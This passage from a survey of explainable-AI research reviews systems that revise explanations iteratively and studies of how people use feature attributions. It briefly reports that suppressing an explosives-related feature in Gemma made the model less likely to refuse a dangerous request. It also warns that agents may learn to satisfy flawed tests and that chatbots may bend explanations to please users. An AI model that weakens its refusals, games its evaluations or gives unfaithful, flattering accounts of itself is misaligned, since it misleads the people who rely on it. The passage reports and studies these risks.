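The one-pass explanation was much worse than no explanation, so revision on these datasets mostly undid the harm of a poor explanation. For the bank customers, the full system beat plain prediction by only 1.8 percentage points. These accuracies may also be slightly too high, because the system used part of the test data to decide when to stop revising.

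The results on the Kuaishou data were more favourable to explanations. Plain prediction was right 65.0% of the time, repeated training with an irrelevant explanation of the same length reached 71.1%, and a real explanation without reflection reached 75.1%. Reflection added the last 2 points. The content of the explanation mattered, not just the extra text.

However, Li judges explanations by the data, and revising an explanation also changes the predictor, as happened when device price disappeared from the rules. The original rules may have accurately described the original predictor, which did give weight to device price.

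### Ellmer starts from the model's own explanation

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a language model decides whether two records describe the same thing. For example, two shops might list the same camera with different details. The model can also generate an estimate of how much each detail contributed to its answer, with little extra computation.

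Teofili and colleagues tested such self-explanations with three language models, ten datasets and several ways of asking. The explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and they agreed poorly with counterfactual evidence about which changes to a record would change the model's answer. Established methods that explain the model from outside were significantly more trustworthy, but they need so many extra runs that Teofili and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for large language models.

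Their hybrid method, Ellmer, uses the self-explanation to guess where to search first. Suppose a pair of records has ten attributes. Trying every combination of present and missing attributes takes 1,024 runs. If the model's own explanation lists five attributes, a search could start with the 32 combinations of those five. Teofili and colleagues report that Ellmer's explanations are similar in quality to those from established methods and require as little as a tenth of the computation.

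This result is the most relevant to feature attribution because Ellmer scores input features without changing the language model. It also suggests that self-explanations can be useful as initial guesses even when they are poor final explanations. However, the first guess may leave out an important attribute. A search limited to the attributes in the guess would keep that error, while a search over all attributes would lose the efficiency gained by starting from a guess.

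### Taking more steps is not the same as revising

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) reports a result that seems to count against iterative methods. The system it describes looks for the cause of an AI agent's bad advice among the documents and instructions the agent used. This is attribution in a broader sense than scoring input features.

In the main example, an agent approves a $45,000 invoice for ordinary processing because a company guide sets the limit for extra review at $50,000. The company had lowered the limit to $25,000, but nobody updated the guide. The agent then ignores two warnings in the company's databases because the guide had no instruction to check them. Several later steps therefore look faulty, although the error began with the guide.

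Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of finding such causes. In one, a language model reads the whole record in a single pass and names the step where the error began. In the other, it goes backwards through the record and judges separately whether each step introduced the error, passed it on or made it worse. The single pass was right for 40% of the records and the step-by-step method for 20%.

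The difference is only two cases out of ten records. It is still plausible, because judging steps separately makes it hard to tell an error from its consequences. In the invoice example, the guide and the ignored warnings both look wrong when judged alone.

The step-by-step method is iterative, but it judges each step only once and can't change a judgment after later findings. It also collects no new evidence, because both methods use the same record. The result supports comparing possible causes side by side, but it doesn't count against testing a conclusion.

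Another part of Zhao and colleagues' system does test its conclusions. It treats the suspected cause as a hypothesis and reads the company's files before recommending a repair. Reading the files matters when a user corrects the agent, because the conversation alone often doesn't show whether the right information was missing or out of date. For faults in the knowledge base's content, the system chose correctly between adding and updating information 83% of the time when it read the files and 33% of the time when it didn't.

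These percentages probably come from very few cases. Zhao and colleagues list 23 such faults among 60 failures. If the system without file access had got only a third of the 23 right, it could have been right about at most 74% of all failures, but they report 90%. They also count a repair as effective if it names the right file and the right kind of change, without running the agent again to see whether it now gives good advice.

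### Is the test independent of the loop?

A loop that keeps revising until it passes a test will tend to do well on that test, even if its explanations are wrong in ways the test can't detect. Stronger evidence comes from a test that played no part in the revisions:

| System | What the loop tests against | Most independent evidence | What that evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIA | The model's scores on images made to fit the description | Planted attributes and real photographs | Revision helps, especially when a model needs two attributes at once |
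| InterpAgent | Seven metrics, which also decide the winner | Changing the feature inside the model | Some descriptions are right, but not that revision improved them |
| RashomonLLM | Real outcomes in the data | Outcomes that a competition kept secret | Better predictions, from a predictor that changes with the explanation |
| Ellmer | The model's answers about altered records | Standard tests of faithfulness on ten datasets | Good explanations at lower cost |
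| TRACE, when it reads the files | The company's documents | Faults planted in those documents | Checking sources helps choose a repair |

Testing a description on new examples reduces the role of luck, but the new examples can still have the same gaps as the old ones. If the same procedure generated the new images and never put a metal bench on a beach, the bench description that mentions only wood would pass on any number of them. Someone who doesn't know the description should therefore choose some of the images.

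Intervening inside the model provides a different kind of evidence. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando increased the activity of a feature that InterpAgent had described as responding to Spanish language and culture. Gemma's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from mentioning "Michael" and the University of Iowa to mentioning "Carlos" and the University of Costa Rica. The ranking does not use intervention results by default, so the loop had not been selecting descriptions for this effect.

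They also reduced a feature related to explosives in a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally. These are a few chosen examples, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando don't compare the results with predictions from the original descriptions. Repeating the intervention for a random sample of features, with both the original and revised descriptions, would test whether revision makes the descriptions more accurate.

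Earlier human work provides another outside check on InterpAgent. Its feature search found two of the four neurons that other researchers had identified by hand in a small model of Python code. The search is unlikely to have relied on memory of their published analysis, because a statistical test selects the neurons. This result is evidence for the search but not for the revised descriptions.

Independence is likely to matter more as the agents improve. The language models in these experiments are well behind the best now available. Stronger models should propose better hypotheses, but they may also get better at satisfying a flawed test. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes a loop in which language models judge how interpretable a tool is. Scores on tests kept out of the loop correlated strongly with performance on later tasks, which suggests that the scores capture something useful. The paper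 still recommends making such tests more robust to increasingly sophisticated agents.

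## Revising explanations with the people who use them

Applicants, loan officers and fraud analysts often know things that could expose a mistake in an attribution. Their objections help only if they understand the attribution scores, and the experimental evidence on whether they do is mixed.

### What people do with scores they receive once

One early experiment included a placebo. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 online participants explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The test used New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Participants saw SHAP scores, the weights of one of two kinds of linear model (ridge and lasso),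 or random numbers, always as the same style of bar chart. The sparse version of the data added eight features, most of them categories. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Data | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 69.5 | 54.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 |
| Dense | 52.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 | 49.5 |
| Both | 61.6 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 54.8 |

SHAP's 69.5% on sparse data is almost 20 points better than guessing, but about nine points better than a placebo of random numbers. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people given useless explanations chose the model with the lower displayed error, a choice that was right in six of the ten sparse examples.

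More recent studies have found that explanations can raise confidence without improving decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. It compared giving no explanation with giving Shapley values, in eight versions that differ in how they represent an absent feature. No version improved the analysts' performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard measures such as deletion tests also poorly predicted which explanations people found clear.

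In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles and let them revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an occlusion heatmap or a written explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

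In a second study, 100 students worked in five groups, and the AI was right on six of ten puzzles. When it was wrong, students who saw its written explanations found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw its probabilities for each option. The differences in error recovery between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and groups of 20 are too small to be conclusive.

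Written explanations did help in the third study, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% with a language model's explanation and 48.5% with its answer alone, while always following the AI would have given 60%. The explanations probably helped because students could check the written argument against the question. Such an argument can be useful without describing how the model reached its answer, so we can infer little about faithful attributions from this result. Cohen and colleagues also changed the AI model between studies, so they can't isolate the cause.

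Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested whether people benefit from more accurate attributions. Their 200 participants saw artificial time series with a highlighted region that was supposed to show what a simulated AI had used. Depending on the group, the highlighted region had a 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% overlap with the region the AI had actually used. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the AI's decisions on 20 new series. The 70% and 55% groups did worse than the 100% group, while the comparison between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive.

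Participants' ratings of their own experience corresponded to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. This result was exploratory, but it matters for revising explanations from feedback because people given faulty explanations, whose complaints would be most useful, may not notice that they have misunderstood the model.

### Three things a complaint can be about

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) says that a successful explanation requires an accurate model, a faithful explainer and a user who interprets the result properly. A complaint about an explanation can therefore call for fixing the model, the explainer or the user's interpretation.

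A lender scores applicants with the formula 10a + 20ab, where a is income and b is credit history. An applicant with full income (a = 1) and half a credit history (b = 0.5) scores 20 points, but she needs 25. Her Shapley values are 15 for income and 5 for credit history.

| What needs correcting | Example | Evidence for the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reading | She thinks a full history would earn her only 5 more points, but it would earn 10 | How the method calculates its scores |
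| The explanation | The lender's staff describe the model as 20a + 10b, which would have approved her | The model's outputs |
| The model | The lender refuses people like her who would have repaid | Repayment records |

Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness before anything else, partly because developers can do so without involving users.

### Correcting the user's reading

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about an application for a higher credit limit. Participants read SHAP charts correctly when asked which features had contributed most. But four also assumed that the sign and size of a score showed how changing the feature would affect the prediction, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem rules out in general.

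More information didn't reliably fix these mistakes. When participants got a dashboard with two other kinds of explanation, some used it to confirm what they already believed. Participants also kept many of their misreadings when a chatbot answered each question with a suitable explanation, because it never told them why the first explanation couldn't be used to answer the question.

Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, which checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot gives the reason and then presents an explanation that can.

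They tested it online with 316 people. Some saw SHAP scores and others saw curves that showed how the prediction changes as one feature varies. Participants practised on two applicants, then answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. For some questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Questions | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Full Navigator |
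|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| SHAP, not answerable | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Curves, not answerable | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

Participants improved on the answerable questions as well as the unanswerable ones, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered their scores on the answerable ones. Extra practice may explain part of the gain, since people with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study and those without one spent about 10. But it can't easily explain the difference between the two chatbots, whose users took about the same time.

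Participants who were told only about the limits of the SHAP scores were less satisfied in one respect. They rated the explanation as less detailed than participants who got no such warning did. A company that chose its explanations by user ratings might therefore remove the warning.

Users can also refine the question. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers queries about a decision tree under conditions the user sets. An applicant could hold her income fixed and ask how much history she needs for approval, then add another condition to the answer. The tree may be the model itself or an approximation of it.

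If the tree only approximates the model, an answer that is correct for the tree can be wrong for the model. Suppose the tree approves anyone for whom 20a + 10b is at least 25. For an applicant with full income, REASONX would report that half a history is enough, but the lender's real formula requires three-quarters. State and colleagues accept that their approach depends on how closely the tree matches the model. They evaluate REASONX with worked demonstrations and comparisons with other tools, which don't show whether using REASONX helps people understand a model better.

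### Treating feedback as belief change

When a user disputes the explanation itself, the system needs a way to determine how much of it to change. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, propose using belief change theory, a branch of logic about how to incorporate new information that may contradict existing beliefs. In their proposal the new information comes from a person, unlike in Paulino-Passos and Toni's non-monotonic account, which concerns conflicts among a system's own explanations.

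Rago and Martinez represent what the system knows as two sets of rules. One records the model's decisions in particular cases, and the other contains general explanations, which may be imprecise. Two rules conflict if some case falls under both and they allow no common decision. Suppose the lender's records contain three kinds of applicant:

- high income, long history ⇒ approved
- high income, short history ⇒ refused
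- low income, short history ⇒ refused

The lender explains its model with the rule "long history ⇒ approved", which fits all three records. A loan officer then proposes the rule "low income and long history ⇒ refused", which conflicts with the explanation but not with the records. Belief change theory favours the smallest change that restores consistency, so a lender that trusts him would narrow its explanation to "high income and long history ⇒ approved". A lender that doesn't trust him would keep the old rule. Running the model on someone with no income and a full history gives 0 points, so the officer is right.

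Next he says "high income ⇒ approved", which conflicts with the second record. A lender that always accepts feedback has to change that record to "approved", even though the model still refuses people who match it. A more sceptical lender could accept only the part of his feedback that fits the records, which is the rule it already has.

Rago and Martinez prove that if the records include every known case and match the model, a set of rules agrees with the model on those cases exactly when it doesn't conflict with the records, so the lender can check a proposed rule against them without running the model again. But the theorem doesn't cover unrecorded cases: "long history ⇒ approved" fitted every record but was still wrong. Their framework can also allow some errors. "High income ⇒ approved" is right for one of the two recorded cases it covers, so it would pass if the lender required only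 50% agreement.

How much to trust the user depends on the setting. Rago and Martinez suggest giving feedback priority over existing knowledge while a developer is debugging a model, about equal weight when a group evaluates it, and less weight after deployment. Giving feedback priority makes sense in debugging because the aim is to change the model. It makes less sense for explaining a model that stays the same, where the officer's experience is at most a reason to test his suggestion first.

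The revisions change the rules but not the model, so the two can diverge. The paper suggests measuring this gap as a possible sign that the model needs retraining. Its analysis is formal, and its examples are not evidence of how real users would respond.

### Contesting the model

Some complaints are about the decision, not its explanation. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue that people should be able to challenge an AI system and get its mistakes corrected. This requires an explanation, grounds for the challenge, a way to correct the system, and interaction between the two sides. They call methods that only suggest how to get a different decision "one-shot", and criticize them for allowing no follow-up questions and assuming the original decision was correct.

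In their example, a lender refuses people who have had career breaks. A feature attribution could show that the breaks counted against an applicant. The model's rules would also show that it treats anyone with a break as lacking continuous employment. An applicant who took parental leave could then object that the rule is biased, and the lender could add an exception.

Leofante and colleagues think computational argumentation suits this process. A program represents reasons as arguments that support or attack one another, then calculates the strength of each argument, taking the others into account. Their paper is a position paper, and the user study it cites in support examines whether people perceive a contestable system as fair, not whether users' challenges correct its errors.

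Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built a system called ArgEval that lets one correction apply to other cases. It uses a language model to read clinical guidelines and write arguments for and against each treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Each argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1 and a condition that says which patients it applies to. For a new patient, ArgEval drops the arguments that don't apply and combines the rest:

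support s = 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ), attack t = 1 − Π(1 − tᵢ)

score = v + (1 − v)(s − t) if s ≥ t, and v − v(t − s) otherwise

Here v is the treatment's initial score, and sᵢ and tᵢ are the strengths of the individual arguments for and against it. Suppose a treatment has an initial score of 0.5, one argument for it with strength 0.8, and one against it with strength 0.6. Its score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a doctor raises the opposing argument's strength to 0.9, the score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Since all patients share the same arguments, the change affects every patient who meets that argument's condition.

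Dejl and colleagues tried this on 360 invented patients and nine treatments, with correct answers from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. For one patient, ArgEval ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. The researchers adjusted the strengths of the arguments about one treatment and clarified two descriptions of patient information that affected the other. Across the dataset, the share of scores that matched the correct answers rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, about 250 more matches out of 3,240.

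The result shows that a correction can carry over to other patients, but the conditions were favourable. The patients differed in only five characteristics, so many resembled the one that Dejl and colleagues corrected. They also chose a version of ArgEval with middling performance, and the same language model without arguments had already matched 87.75%. The researchers made the corrections themselves and left user studies for later. If a doctor made a mistaken correction, it would spread as widely as a good one.

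ArgEval's arguments produce its recommendations, so correcting the explanation also corrects the model. But editing a feature attribution for a neural network, such as a SHAP score, doesn't change the network's decisions.

### When dialogue favours the plausible answer

Conversation can make people trust a system more than they should. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He and Aishwarya (2025) compared a chat interface with a dashboard of explanations. Chat users understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much, and conversations powered by a language model made this worse. He and Aishwarya suspect that explanations lead people to overestimate how well they understand the system.

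An explanation can have this effect even without a conversation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutrally worded explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but accuracy did not change significantly across conditions (p = 0.44). Extremely persuasive wording didn't increase reliance further. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites research in which users found placebo explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

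These experiments measure how people respond, not whether the explanations become less faithful. But they suggest that a system could make an explanation less faithful if it kept revising it until the user was satisfied. For example, suppose a model adds 20 points to a loan applicant's score for income and 10 for repayment history. If the loan officer trusts only repayment records, a chatbot that revises the explanation to satisfy the officer could change these numbers to 0 and 30, which would seem plausible to the officer but be unfaithful to the model.

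The Explanation Navigator has some protection against this. Its language model interprets questions and words the answers, but separate programs calculate the scores from the lender's model. The officer's objection could lead the chatbot to choose a different kind of explanation, but it couldn't change the scores. The language model could still describe the scores badly, so the interface should also show them directly.

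Rago and Martinez discuss ways to protect some of the system's knowledge from revision when explanations are made of rules. Protecting the recorded decisions would stop a user from overwriting what the model did, but the lender would still have to run the model when feedback concerns a new kind of applicant.

It also helps to judge a dialogue by what users can predict afterwards rather than how satisfied they are. Baer and colleagues tested their participants this way, and Xuan and colleagues took the chatbot away before asking their questions. If the loan officer insists on 0 points for income and 30 for history, the lender could ask him to predict the score of someone with a full history and no income. He would presumably say 30, but the model gives 0.
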